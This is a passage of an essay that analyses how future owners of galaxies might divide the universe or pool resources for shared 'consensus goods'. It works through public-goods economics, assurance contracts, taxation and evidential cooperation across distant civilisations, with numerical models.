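| 100 and 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 100 | 50.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, people with mundane values gain nothing from stratification. In the last row, they want the same things as people with exotic values and should refuse it.

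The ordinary desire to survive may have no limit. The scenario *AI 2040* ends with people buying and selling permanent claims to galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 reply, argues that luxuries soon lose their appeal but extra years of life may not, and that someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The reply therefore suggests banning the sale of these claims. It cites Russia's privatisation of state companies as a warning, because ordinary people sold their shares cheaply and a few owners gained control within a decade. A ban would also prevent the trades that could produce a stratified division.

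A star like the Sun releases roughly 10<sup>44</sup> joules over its life. If people could store all of it, this would supply one person with ten kilowatts for about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> years, and a galaxy of a hundred billion such stars would last 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> years. Very few people can have considered living that long. Somebody might want a second galaxy to live even longer, but it would be odd to call that desire mundane.

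Competition for status is a more familiar problem. The desire to own more than one's rivals has no natural limit. Nardo replies that people show off their wealth with expensive things rather than massive ones, so a scarce plot near Earth might confer more status than a cheap galaxy.

Forethought points out that people who bargained now over how to divide the universe might be content with goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods and may bargain over wants that can never be fully satisfied. An early agreement would therefore be easier to reach, but people would be making it before they had thought much about what they wanted from the universe.

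### If one side's ideal is the other's nightmare

Someone who thinks a galaxy's contents are terrible will object to them however far away they are. In the 2015 reading group, one participant imagined a morality that prizes noble struggle and so creates more suffering than happiness. A negative utilitarian would object to it in any galaxy. A commenter on Nardo's essay thought compromise would be impossible between someone who regards nature as a hell of suffering and someone who regards life in an AI-managed environment as torture.

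Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) gives some reason to disagree. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, competing with animal welfarists, who want to eliminate the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of taking control. Victory is worth 100 and defeat zero, so each side's expected value is 50. They could agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the insects that matter least to the ecologists. They would keep some of every species, and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that feel no pain. If the ecologists value this outcome at 60% of victory, both sides get 60 for certain.

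This works because the ecologists care more about some animals than others. It would fail if the two sides wanted exact opposites, or if one of them preferred to gamble. Tomasik gives the example of someone who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that person, a 50% chance of getting all the matter *M* in the reachable universe is worth *M*²/2, while getting half the matter for certain is worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. Even a successful compromise leaves in place 40% of the suffering the welfarists wanted to abolish, which is much less satisfying than the division Nardo describes.

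Nardo responds that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so they should accept some on Earth in return for influence over distant galaxies. This is reasonable as long as the other side doesn't want to fill those galaxies with wildlife. Disputes over particular places on Earth are harder to settle this way, because spare galaxies don't help either side. For example, some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

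A participant in the reading group suggested counting one person's preferences about another only if the other person shares them. You could object to my suffering only if I also objected to it. This rule would stop people from vetoing a distant society just because they disliked its religion, but it would also stop a negative utilitarian from objecting to a noble struggle that everyone involved wanted. A ban on cruelty would also need agreed definitions, and a supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that advanced AI might have to work out exactly what counts as torture and slavery.

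### If the agreement has to last

Distance also makes an agreement hard to enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Representatives from its edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million to return. A trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds of talks, ignoring the expansion of space. But a galaxy that broke its promises could destroy the inspectors.

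Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* uses two distant trading partners, Earl and Andy, to illustrate the problem. Earl runs hedonium for Andy, as promised, while Andy cheats. By the time Earl finds out, he may have kept his side of the deal for two million years, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other partners. The title suggests sending surveillance with every probe as one remedy.

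Tomasik thinks the easiest time to reach an agreement is before anyone launches the first probes. The factions could each take their own region, or send the same agreed mixture everywhere. A uniform mixture removes the reward for seizing extra territory, but it gives up the main advantage of stratification, which is that each side gets the places it values most. He also suggests keeping a balance of factions in every galaxy, so that each could restrain the others locally. None of these arrangements guarantees that minds will keep the same goals for billions of years.

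The reply to *AI 2040* suggests allocating space in stages rather than in one permanent settlement. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years for a later competition or civic process, so they could correct mistakes between rounds. A commenter pointed out that people might clone themselves to claim larger shares, and the author replied that the rules could treat all of someone's clones as one person. Any of these schemes also requires someone able to enforce it, and *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that superintelligent AI systems would have any interest in upholding human property rights.

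### Blending two goods in the same galaxy

Stratification leaves open what to do with the distant galaxies. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* expected many long-term values to compete for them, instead of one exotic value taking them all. A hedonist and someone who wants endless flourishing societies both have linear preferences, and they generally want the same galaxies. They could still gain by making a hybrid good that both consider valuable. In one of Forethought's examples, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom create a society that is very blissful and very wise.

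Suppose two people own one galaxy each. If each makes their own ideal, each gets one galaxy's worth of what they value. If they fill both galaxies with a hybrid that each considers a fraction *h* as good as their ideal, each gets 2*h*. A hybrid that is 80% as good for both gives each of them 1.6, while one that is 50% as good gives each of them 1, the same as without the trade. Neither can more than double what they had, because no hybrid can be better than their ideal.

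That limit applies to owners who start with equal shares. Someone with 1% of the galaxies could gain up to a hundredfold if everyone adopted an excellent hybrid. But the owner of the other 99% could gain only about 1%, so they would have little reason to accept a hybrid that was even slightly imperfect.

Hedonium and flourishing are particularly hard to combine. If a flourishing society needs *k* times as much energy as hedonium to produce the same pleasure, two galaxies of flourishing produce as much pleasure as 2/*k* galaxies of hedonium. A hedonist who would otherwise have one galaxy of hedonium gains only if *k* is less than 2. If *k* is 5, the two galaxies produce as much pleasure as 0.4 of a galaxy of hedonium, so the hedonist should keep their own galaxy. Splitting each galaxy's energy equally between hedonium and flourishing wouldn't help either, because each side would still get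 one galaxy's worth in total.

Having similar values may not make blending any easier. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with each other, since no single act of worship would satisfy them both.

If hybrids are rarely good enough, what distant galaxies contain will depend heavily on who starts with them. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If 1% of people are altruistic, altruists would make up about 10% of those competing for distant galaxies. This is encouraging, but altruists disagree with one another, and great wealth might give many selfish people linear preferences too.

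More trading partners would raise the possible gain, but the hybrid would have to satisfy all of them. A hundredfold gain for a hundred equal owners would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Forethought doubts that such a hybrid usually exists, and in its 2026 paper on moral public goods it is more hopeful about pooling resources for something that everyone values a little.

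## A million galaxy owners and the case for pooling resources

Owners who can't find a hybrid worth making could instead look for something they all value a little. In Forethought's example of a million galaxy owners, each owner values both their own self-sims and consensium linearly, but values a galaxy of their own self-sims a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. Each cares almost nothing about anyone else's self-sims.

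If each of the million owners values a galaxy of consensium at 1, they value a galaxy of their own self-sims at 1,000. Owners who act separately will all make self-sims, and each gets 1,000. If they all make consensium, each gets 1,000,000, because everyone values every galaxy of it. Each owner is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become less selfish.

Not everyone has to take part. When *n* owners pool their galaxies, each of them gets *n* instead of 1,000, so a group of 2,000 already doubles what its members get. If all million take part, the owners can also be much more selfish than in the example:

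| How many times as much an owner values self-sims | Value alone | Value if all million pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 | gains 100,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | gains 1,000-fold |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | gains 10-fold |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | loses half |

The owners in the first three rows would all agree to give up their whole galaxies, although the third owner's preference for self-sims is 10,000 times as strong as the first's. Forethought used to worry that people who agreed about morality would still spend most of their resources on consumption, status or private ideological projects. If this argument is right, what people agree on matters a great deal, and how selfish they are hardly matters below a certain threshold.

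### An old argument about charity

Economists first used this reasoning to explain why people give too little to the poor. Milton Friedman (1962) wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but less easily in a large, impersonal one. Friedman was a famous defender of free markets, yet he accepted this as a reason for the government to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

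*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) formalized the idea. In its example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, a transfer can benefit both of them, and one can defend it without deciding whose happiness counts for more. Before the paper, economists had usually treated redistribution as a pure loss to whoever paid for it.

With only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money. With many people, each is tempted to leave the giving to others, and Hochman and Rodgers thought this temptation might be the reason for having governments. They also pointed out that if Mutt always values a dollar in his own pocket more than a dollar in Jeff's, no transfer between them, even a forced one, can leave both better off. But if a thousand Mutts all care about Jeff, a tax of a tenth of a cent on each gives Jeff a dollar, so each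 Mutt can gain even if he values Jeff's dollar at only one cent. The million galaxy owners are in the same position as the thousand Mutts.

The theory had a mixed reception even among Hochman and Rodgers's colleagues. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the episode, the economist James Buchanan at first made an even broader argument for redistribution than theirs, but had largely rejected that approach by the mid-1970s.

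The AI researcher Paul Christiano later named such things "moral public goods", meaning consensus goods that people want to exist for moral reasons and not for personal benefit. Forethought notes that he was criticizing David Friedman, who had overlooked the problem his father, Milton, described. Milton Friedman's example fits the definition imperfectly, because seeing less poverty on the way to work is a personal benefit. Forethought admits that the line is fuzzy. For example, people want to prevent human extinction partly because they don't want to die themselves. Distant galaxies are a clearer case because their owners will never visit them.

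### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

Forethought's second model adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000, and every good costs $1 per unit. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on self-sims, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium.

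An extra dollar of self-sims always adds 0.025. An extra dollar of basics adds 1 ÷ (2√*x*), which is large at first and falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. A person acting alone therefore spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on self-sims. A dollar of consensium would add only 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, so nobody buys any. A single ruler who owned everything would also buy $400 of basics and spend the rest of the $100 trillion on self-sims.

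Now suppose that all ten billion people agree to match one another's contributions. Each dollar a person gives then puts ten billion dollars into consensium, and is worth

10<sup>10</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.05

to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so everyone stops buying self-sims. It is also more than the last few hundred dollars of basics are worth. The value of an extra dollar of basics equals 0.05 when *x* is 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and gives the remaining $9,900.

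| | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. Utility less than doubles, compared with a thousandfold increase in the first example, because ten billion people are only twice the number needed to make consensium worthwhile. Each person values a dollar of their own self-sims five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium (0.025 ÷ (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)), so matching makes consensium worthwhile only if more than five billion people take part. People would spend nothing on it if 4.9 billion took part, but almost everything if 5.1 billion did.

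This cliff exists because everyone in the model has identical preferences. Real people would differ, so spending on consensium would rise more gradually as the group grew. The model still shows why Forethought wants many people to share power. Nobody has measured how much more people value idiosyncratic goods than consensus goods, but Forethought considers it quite plausible that they will value them a few thousand or a few million times as much, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion.

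### Owners with other preferences

The result depends on the shape of people's preferences, and Forethought tested several alternatives to the linear case. The differences are easiest to see with small numbers. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, which belong either to one ruler or to 100 people with one each. Let *x* be the number of galaxies a person uses for their own idiosyncratic goods and *g* the total number used for consensium. The formulas below are of the kinds Forethought considers, and the table gives the number of galaxies of consensium in each case:

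| What each person values | One ruler | 100 people, uncoordinated | 100 people, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 0.02*g* (both linear) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| √*x* + √*g* (diminishing returns in both) | 50 | 1 | 99 |
| A fixed 2% of their budget for consensium | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *x* up to 1, then no more, plus 0.005*g* | 99 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a person acting alone gives only until the total for consensium equals what they keep for themselves. The ruler reaches that point at 50 galaxies. A hundred separate owners reach it when the common total is about one galaxy, because each keeps almost a whole galaxy. With coordination, each owner's contribution is matched by the 99 other owners, and together the hundred keep only one galaxy. Forethought proves that, for a whole family of such preferences, funding is lowest when many people don't coordinate, higher under one ruler, and highest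 when many people coordinate.

It is therefore risky to spread power before finding a way to coordinate. If people have diminishing returns and fail to coordinate, consensium gets fewer resources than a ruler would have given it. Forethought recommends both spreading power and finding a way to coordinate, and says the case for spreading power must also be weighed against other considerations.

The last row describes people who want only one galaxy for themselves. A ruler with this preference keeps one galaxy and gives away 99. A hundred owners with the same preference each keep their galaxy, even with matching, because giving it up would be worth only 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 to each of them, less than the value of keeping it. If they cared four times as much about consensium, matching would be worth 2 to each of them and they would give everything. So the ruler funds more than coordinated owners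 only when people have satiable personal wants and also care very little about the shared good.

#### Why people might give a fixed share

The third row resembles how people give now. Forethought observes that people rarely donate a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. They seem to decide how much to give without much regard to what it achieves. If galaxy owners behave the same way, they won't devote more resources to consensium even when matching makes each contribution produce ten billion times as much of it.

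One explanation is that a person resembles two bargainers, one selfish and one altruistic, who divide the budget between them. Under standard assumptions, the Nash bargaining solution gives each a constant fraction of the budget, whatever its size. Forethought notes in a footnote that, oddly, the altruistic bargainer in this model cares about how much the person spends on the consensus good, not how much of it exists in total. The good is therefore no longer a public good but something like a personal project of giving.

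The result depends heavily on this. Suppose people instead value the total amount of consensium, with the same formula otherwise, so that a person deciding for everyone would still choose 2%. A hundred uncoordinated owners would then give only about 0.02% of their resources, and coordination would raise this to 2%. Fixed shares make coordination useless only if people want to be givers and care little about what their giving achieves. Some donors are probably like that. Forethought elsewhere treats the "warm glow" of having helped as a private good, since only contributors can enjoy it.

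The bargaining model can also give a more hopeful result, in which the share going to consensus goods rises as a person gets richer. This happens if the selfish bargainer's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources and the altruist's grows in proportion to them. Today's donors might therefore give a small fixed share while their much richer successors give a large one.

#### Who would own the galaxies

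One reason Forethought gives for paying most attention to linear preferences is that people who have them would probably end up with most of the resources. Distant galaxies are a gamble, because another civilisation might already occupy them. Someone with satiable wants will therefore trade away most of their claim to distant galaxies for a safe one near Earth, and someone with linear preferences will gladly accept that trade.

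The argument is plausible, but gambling also leaves fewer owners. Suppose a billion people with linear preferences each accept ten bets in a row, with an even chance each time of quadrupling their holdings or losing everything. They don't insure themselves, because they care only about the expected amount. On average their holdings grow a thousandfold, but only about a million people have anything left. A million owners are more than enough to make pooling attractive if they value self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium, but far too few if the ratio is five billion, as in the second model. The process that favours linear preferences could therefore leave too few owners for pooling to be attractive.

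### Why each owner would rather not contribute

Every owner in the million-owner example wants the agreement but would prefer to be exempt from it. If the other 999,999 owners make consensium, an owner who joins them gets 1,000,000, while one who makes self-sims gets 1,000,999 (999,999 + 1,000). If nobody else makes consensium, the owner gets 1 by making it and 1,000 by making self-sims. Making self-sims is better for the owner by 999 whatever the others do, so selfish owners who decide separately will all make them and end up with 1,000 each.

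Economists call this free-riding. Providers of some public goods have reduced it by charging at least some of the people who benefit. For example, harbour fees, which ships had to pay to use the harbour, may once have funded lighthouses. Nobody can charge for consensium in this way, because once a flourishing civilisation exists in a distant galaxy, everyone who wanted it to exist has what they wanted, whether or not they contributed.

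Social pressure might also get people to pool resources, but Forethought doubts that it works in groups larger than a few hundred or a few thousand. Norms can also form around arbitrary goals, and they are hard to renegotiate if the amount expected of people is wrong. A community of 2,000 would be large enough to gain in the first example, so social pressure might help if people's preferences are only moderately selfish. It could not work for the five billion participants required in the second model.

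### Contracts that depend on other people signing

An assurance contract binds its signatories only if enough other people sign, which gives donors the assurance Friedman thought they lacked. Under the strictest version, nobody contributes unless everybody signs. An owner then risks nothing by signing, because either the contract fails and they keep their galaxy, or they give up one galaxy of self-sims and get a million galaxies of consensium.

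A contract that requires every owner to sign can easily fail. If each of a million owners is 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that all of them do is effectively zero. Some might refuse irrationally, or the designer might have misjudged what they want. Lowering the threshold to 90% leaves room for mistakes but brings back the temptation to free-ride, because each owner can hope that enough others will sign.

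Forethought works out how serious the problem is for 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1 and consensium gets $900. In the model, any payments beyond the 900th are wasted. Each person values $900 of consensium at $9, so if at least 900 others sign, they gain $8 by signing and $9 by not signing. Signing is the better choice only if exactly 899 others sign, because they then gain $8 by signing and nothing otherwise.

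In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person signs with some probability *p* that makes signing and refusing equally attractive. This requires

8 × Pr(*X* = 899) = Pr(*X* ≥ 900),

where *X* is the number of other people who sign, and follows a binomial distribution with 999 trials. (The paper prints 899 trials, apparently by mistake, since 899 people could never provide 900 signatures.) The solution is a *p* of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds about 33% of the time. Everyone would gain eightfold on their dollar, but two times out of three they get nothing.

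The contract is more likely to succeed when the gains are larger. For 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% of self-sims, Forethought finds a 99% chance of success. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract almost always fails, even though success would give each signatory $900 of value for $1. The paper lists the chance of success in that case as 0.001%, but its own equation gives about 0.1%.

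Solving the same equation for the million galaxy owners gives the contract about an 81% chance of succeeding, in an equilibrium where each owner signs with a probability of 90.03%. If they all signed with a probability of 89.9% instead, the contract would fail more than 99.9% of the time. Nothing in the model explains how a million people would arrive at the right probability, and the model also has another equilibrium in which nobody signs.

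The contract also has better equilibria, in which exactly 900,000 owners sign. No signatory withdraws, because each knows that the contract would then fail. This fits a pattern that Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) describe in earlier research. When a public good is all-or-nothing, voluntary participation can produce an efficient result, but when people can provide more or less of it, universal participation may not be an equilibrium. Consensium can be produced in any quantity, and the contract artificially makes it all-or-nothing. Somebody must still choose which 900,000 owners will sign. If a lottery chooses them, the agreement becomes a unanimous contract among 900,000 people, which a single refusal can block.

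Designers have tried to improve on these contracts. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small reward if too few people sign. This makes signing more attractive, but people are still tempted to free-ride because the contract might succeed without them. Quadratic funding matches people's donations from a separate pot of money, but it isn't clear who would fill that pot without taxes.

### A proof that some people will stay out

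Forethought suspects that no voluntary scheme will be reliable, and cites a mathematical result in support. In *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, Saijo and Yamato (2009) point out that economists had designed many schemes for funding public goods on the assumption that everybody must take part. They asked what happens if people can opt out and still enjoy the good.

In one of their examples, the first person has 3 units of money and the second has 4. The first person's utility is the money they keep plus 2 ln *y*, where *y* is the total spent on the public good. The second person's is the money they keep plus 3 ln *y*. A standard scheme, which charges people according to how much they value the good, collects 2 from the first person and 3 from the second.

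| | Joins, as the other does | Stays out while the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 + 2 ln 5 = 4.22 | 3 + 2 ln 3 = 5.20 |
| Second person | 1 + 3 ln 5 = 5.83 | 4 + 3 ln 2 = 6.08 |

Each of the two owners does better by staying out if the other joins, so they won't both join. Saijo and Yamato prove that every scheme of this standard type has this problem for some combinations of preferences and wealth. As the group grows, the combinations for which everyone would join become rarer and eventually disappear.

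They also prove a more general result for groups of more than two, which covers many other schemes. It assumes that existing members don't contribute more in total when another person joins. Most schemes meet this condition, since a new member usually lets the others contribute less. But an assurance contract breaks it, because existing members contribute nothing until the last necessary person signs, and then all contribute at once. The general result is therefore weaker evidence against assurance contracts than it first appears.

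Saijo and Yamato acknowledge a related exception. If the designer could cancel the good unless everybody joined, a scheme should work as long as it left each person better off than they would be without the good. But the designer would need enough power to stop people from producing the good by themselves. Among galaxy owners, that would mean forbidding anyone to build consensium outside the scheme, and a body that could enforce such a rule could probably also collect taxes.

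The proofs also leave some hope for voluntary schemes because they assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and wealth, and cover only a single decision about whether to join. Forethought spent less time looking for schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has contributed so far, and thinks one might work. Laboratory experiments also found more cooperation than the theory predicts. According to Saijo and Yamato, this cooperation emerged through spiteful behaviour. Free-riding is less tempting if other people will accept a loss to spoil it.

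#### Many small groups

Partial cooperation is easier to achieve. In *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, Furusawa and Konishi (2010) looked for groups of contributors that could form voluntarily and withstand free-riding. Such a group always exists in their model, but it usually falls short of what would be efficient for society.

In the million-owner example, a group of 1,001 could hold together. If one member left, the other 1,000 would gain nothing by pooling, so the group would dissolve and the person who left would be worse off. A group of 2,000 is less stable because if one member left, the other 1,999 would keep pooling, and the person who left would be better off by 999.

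A single group of 1,001 would convert only a thousandth of the galaxies. But because the owners' preferences are linear, consensium made by one group doesn't make additional consensium less valuable. The owners could divide into 999 such groups, with one person left over, and each group would have its own unanimous contract. If each owner had a 99.9% chance of signing, about 37% of the groups would succeed, whereas a single contract for all million owners would almost certainly fail.

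The weakness of this plan is that a member's own group gives them only 0.1% more, 1,001 instead of 1,000, and using even a small amount of resources to organise the group would cancel that gain. Saijo and Yamato report that the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson found that even very small transaction costs can upset an efficient voluntary agreement. Small groups would also be useless in the second model, where a group needs more than five billion members to have a reason to pool.

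### Owners who make themselves stop caring

Better technology might remove some obstacles to agreement. A superintelligent adviser could work out what each person wants and offer the deal they would accept. But Forethought describes a way to cheat even this adviser. Someone who expects the offer could alter their own mind beforehand so that they no longer value consensium. They would then refuse any deal that required them to contribute resources. The adviser would foresee this and leave them out, and the others would use their own resources to make the consensium that the person originally wanted.

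Every owner has the same incentive to stop caring about consensium, and if they all do, nobody is left who wants to fund it. An adviser could respond by announcing early that the deal would include everyone who had ever cared about consensium, and would fail if any of them refused. Someone who stopped caring would then ruin the deal, which their earlier self would not have wanted. This requires a way to check the history of people's values, and it works only if the adviser commits before people alter themselves, so owners could race to alter themselves first.

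Someone who cares about flourishing civilisations for moral reasons might be horrified at the thought of an operation to erase that concern, and so be less likely to cheat than owners in the model. But the model is about owners who care a thousand times more about something else, and for them the operation would be worth 999 times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

### Taxing the galaxies

Forethought concludes that taxation is the best method currently known for pooling resources. It favours keeping one or a few governments that can tax citizens and spend the money on goods those citizens vote for. It argues against a libertarian future in which everyone fully controls their own resources, and against one with millions of independent states that no one can compel to contribute. Space-faring societies might need a government anyway, to guard against dangers that could destroy whole galaxies.

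A tax solves the free-rider problem because nobody can refuse to pay, but it falls on people who don't want what it buys. Suppose 600,000 owners value consensium as before and 400,000 value only their self-sims. A voluntary pool of all the supporters would give each of them a value of 600,000. Taxing everyone would raise this to 1,000,000 but reduce each objector's value from 1,000 to zero. Hochman and Rodgers justified redistribution only where it harmed nobody, so their argument would not justify this tax.

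The supporters could exempt the objectors from contributing. That would be fair to people who really don't care, but every supporter would then have a reason to pretend not to care, or to actually stop caring. Unless a government can reliably tell what people want and why, it has to accept some free-riding or some coercion of people who get nothing in return.

Friedman defended taxes that the great majority pay willingly to help an unfortunate minority, but he feared they would turn into taxes that a majority imposes for its own benefit on "an unwilling minority". He saw no remedy except the voters' self-restraint. Forethought concedes that democracies can leave a minority's favourite goods unfunded while taxing that minority for goods it doesn't care about. It would prefer a system, if one could be invented, in which any group of people could fund what they collectively value without forcing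 anyone else to contribute.

A government that can take resources from every galaxy would also hold enormous power, which is in tension with the advice to spread power widely. A small group that captured such a government would be in the same position as the ruler in the second model, who spends nothing on consensium. Forethought thinks cooperation with agents elsewhere in the universe might give even a ruler a reason to fund consensium, but this depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

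### What the pooled resources would buy

The models assume a single consensus good, but real preferences would form a spectrum. Forethought lists some points along it: copies of oneself, societies that share one's nationality or culture, societies of human-like minds, whatever a widely shared ethical system recommends, and whatever is objectively best. Pooling moves resources away from the selfish end, but perhaps not very far.

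Forethought's example is a nationalist in a world of ten billion people, one billion of whom belong to the same nation and feel the same way. Per unit of resources, the nationalist values self-sims at 1, national benefit at 0.01 and consensium at 0.0001. Pooling with fellow nationalists is worth 10<sup>9</sup> × 0.01, or 10 million. Pooling with the whole world for consensium is worth 10<sup>10</sup> × 0.0001, or 1 million. The nationalist therefore prefers the national project. In general, a person prefers a smaller group of size *S* to a larger group of size *L* if

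*S* × *v*<sub>S</sub> > *L* × *v*<sub>L</sub>,

where *v*<sub>S</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub> are the values they place on a unit of each group's good.

The nationalist's choice depends on the size of the nation. If it had 10 million members instead of a billion, the national project would be worth only 100,000 and the nationalist would prefer consensium. With these values, the same is true for any nation with less than 1% of the world's people. Loyalty to very large nations or religions may therefore be a greater threat to consensium than either selfishness or loyalty to small ones.

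The formula also assumes that joining one group leaves the other with nothing, which makes large pools look more stable than they are. Suppose 100,000 of the million galaxy owners are hedonists who value a galaxy of hedonium at 1 and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 0.2. The other 900,000 want only flourishing civilisations. If the hedonists join a common pool for flourishing, they get 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 200,000. If they leave and the pool continues, they get 0.2 × 900,000 from the others' galaxies and 100,000 from their own hedonium, for a total of 280,000. They should stay only if their departure would break up the pool, because they would then get only the 100,000 from their own hedonium.

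A faction with distinctive tastes can free-ride on a larger group much as an individual can. Without a government to hold the pool together, people would probably form several separate funds, and each faction's share of the galaxies would depend on how many it started with. A government that taxed everyone for flourishing would fund no hedonium, but the hedonists would still much prefer this to a world in which all the owners made self-sims. Pooling thus lets people escape purely private projects, but it doesn't settle the dispute between hedonium and flourishing.

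#### Shared goals that are not worth much

A fund can also satisfy its contributors and still use galaxies poorly. Humans might value a galaxy of happy, human-like people at 3 and a galaxy of stranger minds at 1, even if the stranger minds had ten times as much wellbeing. The fund would then produce a tenth of the wellbeing it could have. Forethought expects the problem to be worse when all the contributors come from Earth, since a wider range of minds would be less likely to share a preference for human-like minds.

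Some shared goals could be worse than the nature preserves that Forethought counts as worthless. People might, for example, pool resources to punish wrongdoers far more than they deserve. A hedonist also has reason to regret a fund that harms nobody if it produces something joyless in place of self-sims who would have enjoyed their lives.

Pooling can produce a cruel result even when the desire for it is weak, because all the resources go to whichever shared desire is strongest, even if only slightly. Suppose each of the million owners values a galaxy of flourishing at 1, a galaxy devoted to punishing the wicked at 1.1, and a galaxy of their own self-sims at 1,000. Acting separately, none of them would punish anybody, but if they pooled everything, all million galaxies would go to punishment.

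Forethought doesn't expect harmful funds to outweigh good ones, because most people's values are not directly opposed to one another's. That is a fair reason to expect other people's projects to leave you mostly unharmed, but it offers less protection against a cruel goal that nearly everyone shares, because then the contributors agree and only the victims object. People have good reason to welcome pooling if they expect their values to match the majority's after reflection, and less reason if they expect to be in the minority, because other coalitions may fund things they dislike.

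## Cooperation with agents in other parts of the universe

Forethought hopes that even a sole ruler of every reachable galaxy might fund consensium. Such a ruler would have nobody nearby to pool resources with, but the universe may contain vast numbers of other rulers and galaxy owners, too far away to exchange signals with us. The hope depends on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which means cooperating with distant agents you cannot affect, because your own choice is evidence about theirs.

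### Why one choice is evidence about another

Oesterheld (2017) introduces the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think in similar ways receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while answering D gives the player $5. If everyone answers C, each gets $38, and if everyone answers D, each gets $5. But a player gets $5 more by answering D than C, whatever the others do, and the million galaxy owners face the same problem.

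According to causal decision theory, a player should choose the act with the best effects, which is D. According to evidential decision theory, a player should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the players were exact copies of one another in identical rooms, they would all give the same answer. A player who chose C could then expect $38, and one who chose D could expect $5.

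People who merely think alike provide weaker evidence. Suppose that a player who answers C should consider each of the others more likely to answer C by some amount *d*. Answering C is then better if

19 × $2 × *d* > $5,

which requires *d* to be more than about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

The size of the universe matters because small correlations can add up across many agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of distant agents don't correlate with us at all on this question. If a billion others do, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators. This differs from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Someone who draws a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, can be almost sure of getting many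 blue ones. But the comparison holds only if the correlations exist. A person who gives that a 1% chance is making a single long-odds bet, no matter how many agents there are.

Distance also helps the case for cooperation, because nobody can tell us what agents beyond our reach have decided. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the replies to Hofstadter's letter and reliably tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will choose D. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, and the reason to choose C disappears. On Earth we usually know a good deal about what other people will do, so Oesterheld thinks reasoning from your own choice to other people's has little use here.

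### The multiplier on consensium

An owner who chooses consensium gets evidence that correlated owners elsewhere are choosing it too, and values every galaxy of it. An owner who chooses self-sims gets similar evidence about self-sims, but other people's are worthless to them. Forethought assumes that only an exact copy's self-sims would count as the owner's own. The advantage of consensium is therefore roughly

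correlated agents who share one's consensus values ÷ correlated agents who share one's idiosyncratic values,

where each agent should count in proportion to the strength of the correlation.

Suppose an owner values a galaxy of self-sims 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and there are a billion such owners across the universe. Of these, 100, including this one, are exact copies who will certainly choose alike. The correlation with everyone else is 1%. Choosing self-sims is then evidence of 100 galaxies that the owner values at 1,000 each, or 100,000 in total. Choosing consensium is evidence of about ten million galaxies that the owner values at 1 each. The multiplier is ten million divided by 100, or 100,000, and consensium comes out 100 times better.

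Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. This owner needs a multiplier above 1,000, and only the first row below provides one:

| Share of agents with the owner's idiosyncratic values | Correlation with them | Correlation with everyone else | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 0.001% | 100 |
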